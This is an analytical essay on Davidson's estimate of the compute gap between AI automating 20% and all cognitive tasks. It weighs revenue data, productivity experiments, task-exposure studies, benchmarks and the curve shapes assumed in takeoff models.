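Davidson defines the gap by the paid work that AI could take over, so evidence of usefulness is more directly relevant than test scores. GPT-2 earned almost nothing, GPT-3 supported a small industry of writing and coding tools, and GPT-4 helped OpenAI reach billions of dollars in annual revenue. Even that is tiny compared with the $10 trillion a year that Davidson equates with 20% of tasks. Revenue is a poor measure of work done, though, and in experiments, using a larger model helped people at their jobs much less than exam results would suggest.

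### What customers paid for

OpenAI released GPT-2 for free, in stages, during 2019. A few other developers built products on it, including TabNine, which completed lines of code, and the text adventure game AI Dungeon. Mistakes did little harm in either product, because a programmer could ignore a bad suggestion and a player might enjoy a strange turn in the story.

Of the three models, GPT-3 was the first that OpenAI sold. Selected developers could try it free from June 2020, and in October OpenAI began charging them according to how much text they processed. By March 2021 OpenAI counted more than 300 applications using GPT-3. Start-ups such as Jasper and Copy.ai used it to draft advertisements and product descriptions. GitHub's Copilot suggested code using Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on computer programs. In nearly all these uses, a person read the output and kept what was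 good. The Information reported that OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was about $28 million.

GPT-4 went on sale in March 2023 as part of a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT, and people used it as a general assistant for writing, programming, summarising and tutoring. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $2 billion at the end of 2023, $6 billion a year later and more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to figures the company published in January 2026.

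Revenue therefore rose about seventyfold between 2022 and the end of 2023, but the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 explains only part of the increase. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 with GPT-3.5, and its chat window opened the technology to people who would never have written a program to call GPT-3. Many customers in 2023 were still paying for GPT-3.5.

Revenue can also understate how much work a technology does. Davidson gave 80,000 Hours the example of farming, which made up nearly all economic output in 1500 and makes up less than 5% today, because machines and better methods made food cheap. If AI made a task almost free, that task would make up almost none of measured output. Davidson therefore fixes each task's weight at what people earned from it in 2020.

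### Time saved per tenfold increase in compute

Most experiments on AI at work compare people who have a model with people who don't. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, also varied the size of the model, which makes it possible to estimate how much extra compute helps a worker.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators through freelancing websites. Each translated one text from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic without help, then five more either alone or with one of 13 language models, which Merali assigned at random. Each text took about ten minutes. Experienced translators graded the translations out of seven, and participants earned a bonus for each high grade.

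Having a model cut the average time from 601 seconds to 414. For people with a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute cut the time by a further 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points. Merali converts this to a time saving of 22.7% per "GPT-jump", a 70-fold increase in compute that is close to the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

That figure comes from fitting a straight line to time in seconds, which gives a saving of about 51 seconds per tenfold increase in compute. If extended, the line would reach an average time of zero after about eight more orders of magnitude (OOMs). Merali also fitted a line to the logarithm of time, which gives a saving of about 9% per tenfold increase and never reaches zero. Both fits use data from the same translators, covering only a little over 2 OOMs of compute, which is too short a range to show which fit would hold at higher compute.

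The gains were also uneven. Translators who were slower than the median on the unaided text saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, while the faster half saved 4.9%. On this evidence, a larger model would save an employer of skilled translators little time, even if it made weaker translators much faster.

Much of the benefit came from having even a fairly small model. Merali estimates that a model trained on 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's total, would give 55% of the gain from the largest model in the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One trained on 10²⁴ FLOP would give 73%. The original GPT-3 may have helped translators less than this, because the analysis relates time to compute without separating out the models' release dates, and some of the benefit could have come from newer training methods.

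In a second experiment, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) covers a wider range of work and tries to make that separation. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report on a company's expansion, testing whether one version of a web page worked better than another, or making slides. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants again worked alone or with one of 13 models, and earned $15 per task, or $30 if an expert in the field graded the work at least five out of seven.

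| | Translators, 2024 | Consultants, analysts and managers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 | more than 500 |
| Typical task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time saved per tenfold increase in compute | 12.3% (p = 0.001) | 6% (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Change in grade per tenfold increase, people using AI | +0.25 | none detectable |
| Time saved per year of model progress | not estimated | 8% (p ≈ 0.04) |

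The saving per tenfold increase in compute was half as large as in translation, and it could easily be due to chance. Its p-value of 0.31 corresponds to a 95% interval from about 16% less time to 6% more. The evidence is stronger for a saving per year of model progress, which combines compute with everything else that improved.

Merali divides the yearly time saving between training compute and everything else that changed. On a logarithmic scale, time fell by 0.083 a year. Training compute in the sample grew about sixfold a year, or 0.79 OOMs, and each OOM was associated with a fall of 0.061. Merali therefore attributes 0.79 × 0.061, or 0.048, to compute, and the remaining 0.035 to better algorithms, better data and anything else that changed with time. The abstract gives the shares as 56% and 44%, though these rounded numbers give 58% and 42%.

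The split between compute and better methods is very uncertain, because the interval on the compute estimate is wide enough for compute to account for none of the saving or all of it. The estimate also ignores release dates. Newer models tend to be larger, so some of the saving attributed to compute probably came from better methods. Still, a roughly even split is consistent with the earlier estimate that physical compute supplied 1.8 of the 3.4 OOMs of effective compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

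At these rates, scale alone would take a very long time to remove people from the work. Halving a translator's time would take about 7 OOMs of compute by the logarithmic fit, and halving a consultant's about 11. But a worker who uses AI still has to read the task, write a prompt and check the answer, which takes time however good the model is. When AI can do the whole task, the employer can drop those steps, and the worker's time on the task falls from several minutes to zero. Measurements of how much AI helps workers could therefore show slow, steady gains until the task is automated.

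The 2025 experiment has some direct evidence of this. Merali had graders mark the models' unedited answers to the analytical and writing tasks. These grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than six out of seven. People working alone averaged 3.5, while those working with AI averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had. The people working with AI improved the drafts of weak models but made the drafts of strong ones worse.

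A jump of 1.8 OOMs added about 0.9 grade points when the model worked alone and nothing measurable when a person decided the final output. The results for assisted workers alone would suggest that model quality had stopped mattering. Davidson's definition is closer to the case where the model works alone, because it covers what AI could do if firms rearranged their work around it.

AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical and writing tasks, but by only $0.34 on tasks that need several steps and other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The second gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants had only a text chat, and the models couldn't open files or operate programs. Agents available by late 2025 could do both, so the experiment probably understates what AI could contribute to such work by then.

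Combining older studies doesn't give a reliable longer trend. Merali notes that call centre workers became 14% more productive with a model trained on roughly 10²³ FLOP, while people doing writing tasks gained 40% from ChatGPT, which took roughly 10²⁴. Those studies differ in the work, the workers and how they used the model, so the difference in gains can't be attributed to the tenfold increase in compute.

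### Tasks exposed to GPT-4

Merali measured gains on chosen tasks, whereas Davidson needs the share of all tasks that AI can do. The best-known attempt to survey the whole economy is *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which came out in the same month as GPT-4. People and GPT-4 read descriptions of the tasks in American jobs and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. The paper calls tasks that meet this test "exposed".

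About 15% of tasks were exposed to a language model alone. With software built on top of the model, such as a tool that searches a company's records, the share rose to between 47% and 56%. About 19% of workers had at least half of their tasks exposed.

Exposure is a much weaker condition than automation, so the estimate of 47% to 56% does not mean that GPT-4 had passed Davidson's 20% mark. If AI halves the time for a task, a person still does the other half. If all tasks took equal time and AI exactly halved the exposed ones, a language model alone would save 7.5% of working time, and one with all the extra software would save 24% to 28%. Much of that software did not exist in 2023, and Eloundou and colleagues judged descriptions of tasks rather than watching a model do them. Their headline share also does not weight tasks by pay.

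Counting jobs instead of tasks makes the dependence on software clearer. In the 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks exposed to a language model with a simple interface. Including current and likely future software raises that share to 46%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same ratings to employment data and finds that AI could do about 1% of jobs entirely, and that 29% of jobs offer no scope for replacing people.

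Forecasts of economic growth also use exposure estimates, which can be mistaken for Davidson's measure. Merali projects that AI will raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years by multiplying three numbers: the 19.9% of tasks exposed to AI, an average productivity gain of 175% on those tasks, and labour's 57% share of costs. The 19.9% resembles Davidson's 20% only by coincidence. Merali keeps the share of tasks fixed for the whole decade while the gain on each task grows, whereas Davidson wants to predict how the share grows with compute, up to 100%.

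### Where Davidson put the 20% point

In early 2023, Davidson wrote in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that AI was "quite far" from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. AI's economic impact was below $100 billion a year, less than a fifth of the value of 1% of tasks. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he used two rough methods to estimate that distance in compute.

One was his impression of how much each order of magnitude of compute had improved the GPT models. He thought that a training run about 300 times larger than the largest as of mid-2022, which had used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would still fall short of the 20% point. That puts the point above 10²⁷ 2020-FLOP, and he thought it was probably above 10²⁸.

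The other method extrapolated AI's economic value. Market estimates suggested that this value was doubling every two years, and the largest training run grew about tenfold in the same time. Davidson assumed, generously, that the AI of 2022 could already do 1% of tasks. Reaching 20% would then take a little over four doublings, and so a little over 4 OOMs more training compute, for a total above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

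Starting from the $100 billion that Davidson treated as an upper limit, the same method needs 6.6 doublings and gives about 10³¹. Starting from $10 billion, the low end of the market estimates he cites, it gives 3 × 10³⁴. Davidson acknowledged that a lower starting value would raise the bound, and also that AI might begin to add more value per OOM. OpenAI's revenue grew much faster than he assumed, doubling about six times while compute rose by less than 2 OOMs. But a company that starts from almost nothing can double its revenue quickly, so this is weak evidence about the whole economy.

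The best-guess version of Davidson's model uses 10³² for 20% of tasks. He got this number by subtracting his 4 OOM gap from 10³⁶, his figure for full automation, rather than from either method. The 10³⁶ figure started from a colleague's estimate of 10³⁵ for AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, which relied largely on comparison with the human brain. Davidson added 1 OOM because he thought full automation would be harder. His direct evidence about the AI of 2022 suggested only that the requirement for 20% of tasks was probably above 10²⁸, and the 10³² he used is 10,000 times higher than that.

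In May 2023, Davidson suggested to 80,000 Hours that GPT-4 could be doing 10% of tasks within a year. If so, 10³² 2020-FLOP looks doubtful as the requirement for automating 20% of tasks. The middle estimates put GPT-4's effective compute between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁶ 2020-FLOP, depending on whether post-training counts. Going from 10% to 20% of tasks would therefore require compute to grow by more than 5 orders of magnitude, while automating the remaining 80% would require only 4 more.

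Nothing in Davidson's evidence suggests a curve of that shape, though one is possible. It would have a batch of easy office tasks, then a long stretch where little else becomes possible, then many more tasks becoming possible quickly. If GPT-4 was near 10%, the whole curve more likely lies several OOMs lower in compute than his model assumed. He drew a similar conclusion about the top of the curve, saying that 10³⁶ was too high.

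But the 10% figure was a tentative remark, and the case for it was weak, resting partly on GPT-4's exam results. Martínez's reanalysis considerably lowers the most famous of these, the bar exam result, and no exam shows whether a firm could hand the work over to GPT-4. In the same interview, Davidson pointed out that moving from paper records to computers took decades because firms had to retrain staff and get customers to fill in new forms, but his definition allows one year for such changes.

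Ten percent of tasks would have been worth about $5 trillion a year. At the end of 2024, well after Davidson's year had ended, OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion. If customers received work worth a hundred times what they paid, so that a $20 monthly subscription replaced $2,000 of labour, that work would be worth $600 billion a year, or just over 1% of tasks. Other companies also sold AI, and firms may have been slow to use it, but it would be surprising if firms had passed up trillions of dollars in easy savings. GPT-4's share of tasks was probably a few percent at most, which makes it much more plausible that reaching 20% would take far more compute than GPT-4 used.

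### Whether AI has passed 20%

Several newer measures test AI on paid work directly. Their results differ so widely that one could suggest that AI passed 20% in 2025 and another that it had barely begun.

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, gives the highest figures. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and other professionals compared the models' results with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the expert on 48% of tasks, and GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, did so on 12%. By December 2025 OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2. Taken at face value, that figure is far above 20%. But each task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and required a single piece of work. Merali notes that such evaluations also test the model in isolation,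 not as part of a team.

Results on the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, are nearly the opposite. The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. The typical project took more than ten hours. When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent produced work that a client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure is probably much higher now.

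These two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose a project has ten parts, an agent gets each part right 70% of the time, and one bad part makes the whole project fail. The agent then completes 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3%, of its projects. Davidson counts the smallest subtasks of a job, so by his definition this agent might be able to do most of the work, if somebody could cheaply do the other parts. If passing work back and forth costs more than it saves, the agent can't readily perform even the parts it gets right.

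Anthropic's Economic Index measures use instead of ability, by sorting conversations with Claude according to the occupational task they resemble. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% a year earlier. If every job had equally many tasks, that would mean some use in at least 12% of all tasks. However, one person asking for help with a task counts as use, whether or not the answer was any good, and tasks that companies could automate but haven't tried don't count. The index could therefore overestimate or underestimate Davidson's share.

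GDPval covers a wide range of occupations, but its tasks are already separated from the rest of the job. The Remote Labor Index includes more of the planning and checking that connect the tasks in a job, and models did much worse on it. It seems likely that by late 2026 AI could do more than 20% of the subtasks in computer-based work but still couldn't take over many whole jobs.

It is less clear whether AI has passed 20% of all cognitive tasks. None of the three measures covers the moment-to-moment judgement of plumbers, cleaners and nurses, which Davidson counts as cognitive and weights by pay. If computer work accounted for half of all pay in 2020 and AI could do none of the rest, AI would have to do 40% of the computer work to reach 20% overall.

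If AI is crossing the mark at about this time, Davidson's starting point was closer to right than it seemed from GPT-4. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, fivefold annual growth in compute and the standard threefold annual gain from algorithms put a leading 2026 model at about 4 × 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP, 1.4 OOMs below the 10³² in Davidson's model. With his more cautious 1.3-fold annual gain from algorithms, the figure would be only about 2 × 10²⁸, so the gap between his guess and the outcome depends mostly on the assumed gain from algorithms.

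## From the size of a jump to the width of the gap

The effective FLOP gap depends on how much the compute requirement varies across tasks, whereas a jump from one GPT model to the next is how much better one system became at whatever people tried it on. Estimating the gap from the jump requires assuming some relation between them, and different assumptions that fit the same facts give gaps anywhere from 1.4 to 35 OOMs.

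### Progress within one domain

An outside reviewer raised this problem before Davidson published his estimates, and rated its severity as high. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* describes the gap as the distance in training compute between the easiest economically useful task for AI and the hardest, and doubts that progress within a single domain is relevant to it at all. The document is unsigned, but David Schneider-Joseph probably wrote it, because it recommends Moravec's landscape as a way to frame the question and Davidson thanks him for that point in the *Takeoff speeds report*.

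The reviewer's main evidence is that AI crossed the whole range of human skill in many domains before reaching the bottom of that range in others. Go programs beat the world's best players in 2016, when no program could write a passable essay. Knowing how much compute it took to get a Go program from amateur to champion would not have told anyone how much a program needed to write essays.

A hypothetical example shows how little the two quantities constrain each other. Suppose AI needs 2 OOMs more compute to go from beginner to professional level in each of chess, translation and nursing. If it reaches beginner level at 10²⁰ FLOP in chess, 10²⁵ in translation and 10³⁰ in nursing, then it reaches professional level in nursing 10 OOMs after chess. If it reaches beginner level in all three between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, then it reaches professional level in all three within 1 OOM. A researcher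 who studied only one of the three fields would measure 2 OOMs in both cases.

So evidence from one domain can make the gap look too narrow, because it leaves out the differences between domains, or too wide, because the full range of human skill is larger than the range people get paid for. In Go, as the reviewer points out, only the very best players can make a living, and much of the distance between a beginner and a champion comes from practice and motivation.

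Davidson accepts much of this. He treats his figure from GPT and Go as a soft lower bound because crossing the human range in one domain is easier than crossing it in all of them, and he lists many reasons why domains differ. Some tasks have far more examples to learn from than others, and some have answers that are much easier to check than to find. Driving demands far more reliability than drafting an email, and a robot that learns in simulation must then work in the real world. But he thinks the objection applies mainly to Go and is "only somewhat true" of the GPT models, because cognitive tasks as a whole aren't much broader than language-based ones.

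This reply has some merit, because language isn't a single skill like Go. Translating a contract, debugging a program and answering a customer's complaint are all language-based tasks, and Davidson had already guessed that going from 20% of such tasks to all of them would take two more jumps. That guess is about differences between tasks, which is what the reviewer wanted him to consider.

The guess still rests on the wrong kind of evidence. Davidson had seen how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, but that impression is almost no evidence about tasks that neither model could begin to do. His claim about language also fits badly with his own definition of a cognitive task, which includes the physical judgement of plumbers, cleaners and nurses. Text contains little of the knowledge that this judgement requires. If AI needs several more OOMs of compute for that work than for office work, the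 gap is several OOMs wider than any comparison of language models would suggest.

### Lower bounds and best guesses

Davidson writes in a footnote that he based his overall estimate of 4 OOMs partly on a weighted average of his figures. The reviewer objects that several of those figures are lower bounds, which shouldn't be averaged. If one person shows that a suitcase weighs at least 5 kilograms and another shows that it weighs at least 20, then it weighs at least 20, and it would be a mistake to average the two bounds and get 12.5.

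Davidson, for example, concludes from studies of human brain volume that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 steps of 10%, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He thinks that range would probably cover the gap. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, making a network ten times larger takes 2 OOMs more training compute.

The reviewer accepts this as a lower bound, possibly a very loose one. Paid work does become more demanding as one goes up the IQ scale, but tasks also differ in how hard they are for a machine compared with a person. The reviewer imagines a chart with the IQ a task demands along the bottom and its extra difficulty for machines up the side. Davidson's calculation covers the distance from left to right. Automation has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right, which is further. (The reviewer also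 thinks the 2 OOMs should be 1, since there is no evidence that people with larger brains learn from more data.)

Taking the largest bound instead of the average changes the result. Davidson's lower bounds are 3 OOMs from differences between domains, 4 from the GPT models and Go, and 5 from the length of the problems AI has to train on. The last bound comes from how long a trainer needs to tell whether a change to the model helped, which ranges from ten seconds on some tasks to a month on others, about 260,000 times as long. Davidson gives this argument little weight because he isn't sure the concept is useful. Without it, the largest bound is 4 OOMs, which is also his best guess. A best guess should be above a lower bound, so his is too low under the reviewer's rule.

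But the rule works only when the bounds are certain, and these aren't. Suppose five methods each estimate the same true bound of 3 OOMs, with a typical error of 1 OOM. The largest of the five estimates will be about 4.2 OOMs on average, because it tends to be the one with the biggest upward error. Each of Davidson's figures could easily be wrong by more than 1 OOM. The best procedure is between his and the reviewer's, giving the higher bounds more weight than an average does without trusting the highest one completely.

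The reviewer's definition of the gap is also wider than Davidson's, because it starts at the easiest task rather than when AI can do 20% of tasks. In Davidson's model, the distance from the first few tasks to all of them is one and a half times his gap, so a bound of 6 OOMs on the whole range implies a bound of only 4 OOMs on his gap.

The blogger Scott Alexander drew a more modest conclusion from the GPT models in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023). GPT-4 is better than GPT-3, but perhaps not by as much as an AI that does all jobs would be better than one that does 20% of them, which suggests that the gap is more than the 2 OOMs between GPT-3 and GPT-4. An advantage of this argument is that we only have to judge that one more such jump would not be enough, without estimating how many would be. If the jump is measured in effective compute, the middle estimates would raise the lower bound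 to 2.7 OOMs, or 3.4 with post-training.

Even this could fail if most jobs become possible at nearly the same time. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, there are 100 basic tasks, every job is made up of 90 of them, and firms find it impractical to bring AI into a job until it can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the basic tasks one at a time in random order, hardly any job changes until it has learned almost 90 of the 100, and then nearly all jobs change together. In such an economy, AI could go from 20% to 100% with a much smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because most of the progress would come before the 20% point.

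### Finnveden's extrapolation of benchmark scores

Davidson also had evidence about differences between tasks, and the reviewer thought it deserved much more weight. It comes from Lukas Finnveden's 2020 *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which projected how larger successors to GPT-3 would score on OpenAI's tests.

Brown and colleagues had trained and tested eight models of different sizes. Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and rescaled the scores so that zero meant random guessing and one meant the best possible result. Finnveden then plotted each category's scores against the models' loss in predicting text. Plotting against size would have been misleading, because all eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed. Finnveden extended the trends in two ways, using straight lines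 for eight categories, leaving out three whose trends clearly weren't straight, and S-shaped curves that level off near the top for ten. Finnveden used OpenAI's scaling laws to convert loss into compute.

Most categories improved at surprisingly similar rates. Finnveden thought near-perfect scores were at least 3 orders of magnitude of compute away, and that developers who just kept scaling would more likely than not reach them after 5 to 6 orders of magnitude.

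Davidson used the graphs to answer a different question, namely how much compute separates the first category to pass 90% from the last. The answer was about 4 OOMs with straight lines and 5 with S-curves. He then made several adjustments:

| Step | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|
| First to last category, read from the graphs | 4 to 5 |
| Leaving out text completion, which is almost the same as GPT's training task | about 4 |
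| Allowing for the Chinchilla scaling law | about 3 |
| Adding 2 because paid work is more varied than these tests | about 5 |

This method avoids the reviewer's main objection because it compares the compute that different tasks require. It also doesn't rely on impressions of how big a jump was or guesses about how many jumps remain. Anyone can repeat the calculation and disagree with a particular step.

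Its weakest step is the last, in which Davidson adds 2 OOMs, two fifths of the total, for the variety of real work. He has no measurement to support this allowance, which has to cover everything that text benchmarks leave out, including work people do with their hands and eyes. He mentions one comparison that suggests it could be much larger. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, had about as many parameters as the first GPT model but took 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, compared with 10¹⁹. The difference is 4 OOMs, perhaps because AlphaStar had to learn from long games with noisy results. The reviewer notes that if some jobs need training like AlphaStar's and others need training like GPT's, those 4 OOMs might come on top of the 4 between language tasks, for a total of more than 8.

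The choice of tests also affects the spread. Researchers pick benchmarks that current models find difficult but not impossible, which narrows it. But some tests are hard only because their designers made them hard for language models, and including these widens it. ANLI, for example, tests whether one statement follows from another. People wrote questions to fool a model, researchers trained a new model on those questions, and people then tried to fool that one, for three rounds. GPT-3 barely did better than guessing. Finnveden didn't extrapolate ANLI, so Davidson's range of 4 to 5 OOMs excludes it. Including it would have widened the range, but few employers need anyone to answer such questions.

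The two ends of the range don't match the two ends of the gap either. Finnveden expected that a model with near-perfect scores would make it fairly easy to automate much of customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, but probably not the majority of economic activity. So the point where the last category passes 90% is well short of full automation, and nothing links the point where the first category passes to 20% automation. The 4 to 5 OOMs describe how much one collection of language tests varies. They are the best GPT evidence for a rough lower bound on how much all cognitive tasks vary.

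### From two shares of tasks to a gap

If forecasters knew what share of tasks each model can readily perform, they could estimate the gap without relying on impressions or benchmarks. The shares for two models, along with how much more compute the later one used, are enough to fit a simple curve and estimate the gap from it. Nobody has measured these shares, so the calculation below is an illustration, and its results mainly show how much the estimate depends on them.

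Suppose that the compute each task needs, expressed in OOMs, follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) when tasks are weighted by pay. Most tasks need a middling amount, a few need very little and a few need an enormous amount. The share of tasks that AI can do with training compute C is then

$$\text{share}(C) = \Phi\left(\frac{\log_{10} C - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here μ is the requirement of the middle task, σ is the spread of the curve in OOMs, and Φ gives the fraction of a bell curve below a given point. Each share of tasks corresponds to a position z on the curve, measured in spreads from the middle. This position is −2.58 for 0.5% of tasks, −1.64 for 5%, −0.84 for 20% and 2.33 for 99%.

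Take a jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 of 2 OOMs, and suppose that it raised the share from 0.5% to 5%. The jump then moved AI from −2.58 to −1.64, or 0.93 spreads. If 0.93 spreads is 2 OOMs, one spread is about 2.1 OOMs. Going from 20% to 99% covers 3.17 spreads, which is 6.8 OOMs. In general, for a jump of J OOMs from share a to share b,

$$\text{gap} = J \times \frac{3.17}{z_b - z_a}$$

The fraction serves as n, the number of further jumps, which Davidson had to guess. The table gives results for several pairs of shares and for jumps of 2 and 3 OOMs.

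| GPT-3's share | GPT-4's share | Further jumps from 20% to 99% | Gap if the jump was 2 OOMs | Gap if the jump was 3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 10% | 3.0 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| 1% | 5% | 4.6 | 9.3 | 13.9 |

The table includes Davidson's two further jumps, but also gaps more than twice as wide as his. Because the gap is measured in effective compute, a jump is probably closer to 3 OOMs than to 2. Using 3 instead of 2 makes every gap 50% wider.

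The result is most sensitive to the inputs that are hardest to estimate. Raising GPT-3's share from 0.1% to 0.5%, with GPT-4 at 5%, widens the gap by 2.4 OOMs. At Davidson's simple pace of half an OOM a year, that adds almost five years between partial and full automation. People earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, so these shares mean firms could have handed GPT-3 work worth $50 billion or $250 billion a year. No survey of tasks is precise enough to distinguish the two.

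The errors grow because both models were at the far left of the curve. A forecaster sees AI move about one spread there and has to extrapolate to a gap more than three spreads wide, so any mistake about the jump grows in proportion. In the row from 0.5% to 5%, for instance, an extra OOM in the jump adds 3.4 OOMs to the gap.

The top of the curve is also a problem. The calculation stops at 99% because a bell curve never reaches 100%, so full automation would take infinite compute. With the shares at 0.5% and 5% and a jump of 2 OOMs, getting from 20% to 99% takes 6.8 OOMs, getting to 99.9% takes 8.4, and getting to 99.99% takes 9.8, so each additional nine adds more than an OOM. People do all of these tasks with finite brains, so the real requirement is presumably finite, but nothing about GPT-3 or GPT-4 shows what it is. Anyone who uses a curve like this has to decide how many of the hardest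 tasks to ignore.

Nor is there any particular reason to choose a bell curve. Many other curves pass through the same two points, and the simplest ones disagree enormously:

| Curve through 0.5% and 5%, 2 OOMs apart | OOMs from 20% to 99% |
|---|---|
| Exponential: the share grows tenfold every 2 OOMs | 1.4 |
| Logistic: the odds that AI can do a random task grow by a constant factor per OOM | 5.1 |
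| Bell curve | 6.8 |
| Straight line: the share grows by 2.25 percentage points per OOM | 35 |

The straight line is hard to believe, since it would mean that AI needs about 7 more OOMs to get from GPT-4 to 20% automation. The exponential curve would mean that AI automates tasks faster and faster until suddenly none are left, which also seems odd, though Davidson's example of the 100 basic tasks comes close to it. Ruling out both still leaves many possible curves.

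The reviewer's objection can also be stated precisely in these terms. Suppose half of all cognitive work, by pay, is office work and the other half is physical judgement of the kind a plumber uses. Each half has its own bell curve with the same spread, but the curve for physical judgement lies D OOMs higher. If D is 6 or more, GPT-3 and GPT-4 can do practically none of the physical half. Their shares of 0.5% and 5% of all tasks are then 1% and 10% of office tasks, which gives a spread of 1.9 OOMs. The gap from 20% to 99% of all tasks is D + 4.4 OOMs, which is 10.4 if D is 6 and 14.4 if D is 10. The two GPT models have the same shares in both cases, so no measurement of those models could distinguish between them.

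Finnveden's categories offer another way to estimate the spread. In a random sample of ten tasks from a bell curve, the easiest and hardest are about 3.1 spreads apart on average, which happens to be almost the same as the distance from 20% to 99%. Finnveden extended ten categories with S-curves, and Davidson read a range of about 5 OOMs from them, which implies a spread of 1.6 OOMs and a gap of 5.1. Davidson treated the range between the first and last category as the gap. That shortcut would be reasonable if the bell curve is right and the categories were typical of paid work, but the categories aren't typical of it.

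### How existing models draw the curve

A full economic model of automation has to specify the share of tasks AI can do at every level of compute, so whoever builds one has to choose the shape of that curve. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson sets the compute for full automation and the size of the gap, and the program calculates the rest. On a logarithmic scale of compute, it places the first tasks one and a half gaps below full automation and the 50% point four sevenths of a gap below it. It adds a few points in between and joins them all with straight lines. With Davidson's best guesses, AI can do its first tasks at 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP, 20% of tasks at 10³², half at about 5 × 10³³ and all of them at 10³⁶.

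On this curve, each OOM adds more tasks than the one before, from about 9 percentage points per OOM at the bottom to 22 at the top. Davidson thought this acceleration very likely, because recent OOMs had made so few tasks possible. The model makes the distance from roughly 1% to 20% of tasks half as wide as the gap, but his best guess was that this distance is about as wide as the gap, or wider. He kept the narrower version so that the model could handle wide gaps. If full automation took only 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap were 4 OOMs, equal distances would put 1% of tasks at 10²² FLOP. Developers had passed that level long before, yet AI was not adding anything like $500 billion a year to the economy.

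Because the shape is fixed in this way, raising the estimate for the hardest tasks has the odd effect of lowering it for the easiest ones. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, but leaves the 20% point at 10³². The gap widens from 4 to 7 OOMs, and the lower part of the curve stretches with it, so the first tasks move down from 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10²⁸. Davidson acknowledged that other shapes, such as the bell curve, would change his results somewhat, but he suspected that the width of the gap mattered more than the details of the shape.

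Epoch AI made a simpler choice in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation and economic growth affect each other. The share of tasks stays at an initial level f₀ until effective compute reaches a threshold C₀. It then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100% at T:

$$f(C) = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\,\frac{\log C - \log C_0}{\log T - \log C_0}$$

By default, f₀ is 10% and T is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP. The 10% includes work that ordinary computers took over decades ago, so it doesn't mean that recent AI could do a tenth of what people were paid for in 2020. Epoch AI sets the threshold as a fraction of the distance between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025, which it put at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That distance is 10.8 OOMs and the default fraction is 0.55, so the rise from 10% to 100% takes 5.9 OOMs, including 5.3 for the part from 20% to 100%.

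Epoch AI describes its evidence for the fraction as weak. It reasoned that AI might begin to automate a substantial amount of work within about a decade, partly because Davidson and Eloundou and colleagues had suggested this, and that compute would grow by about 5 OOMs in that time. This puts the threshold near 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. *GATE* also lets users choose fractions between 0.4 and 0.8, which correspond to 4.3 and 8.6 OOMs. For the low end, Epoch AI notes that several AI researchers expect rapid improvement from fairly small increases in compute. It also assumes that 2 OOMs could take AI from insignificance to automating half of the economy. Because Epoch AI's reasoning relies partly on Davidson, the similar width of its gap is not independent support for his.

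The table compares the two models with the bell curve from the earlier example, in which a jump of 2 OOMs raised the share from 0.5% to 5%.

| OOMs of effective compute | Davidson's best guess | GATE's defaults | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% of tasks | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 50% to 90% | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 20% to 99% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

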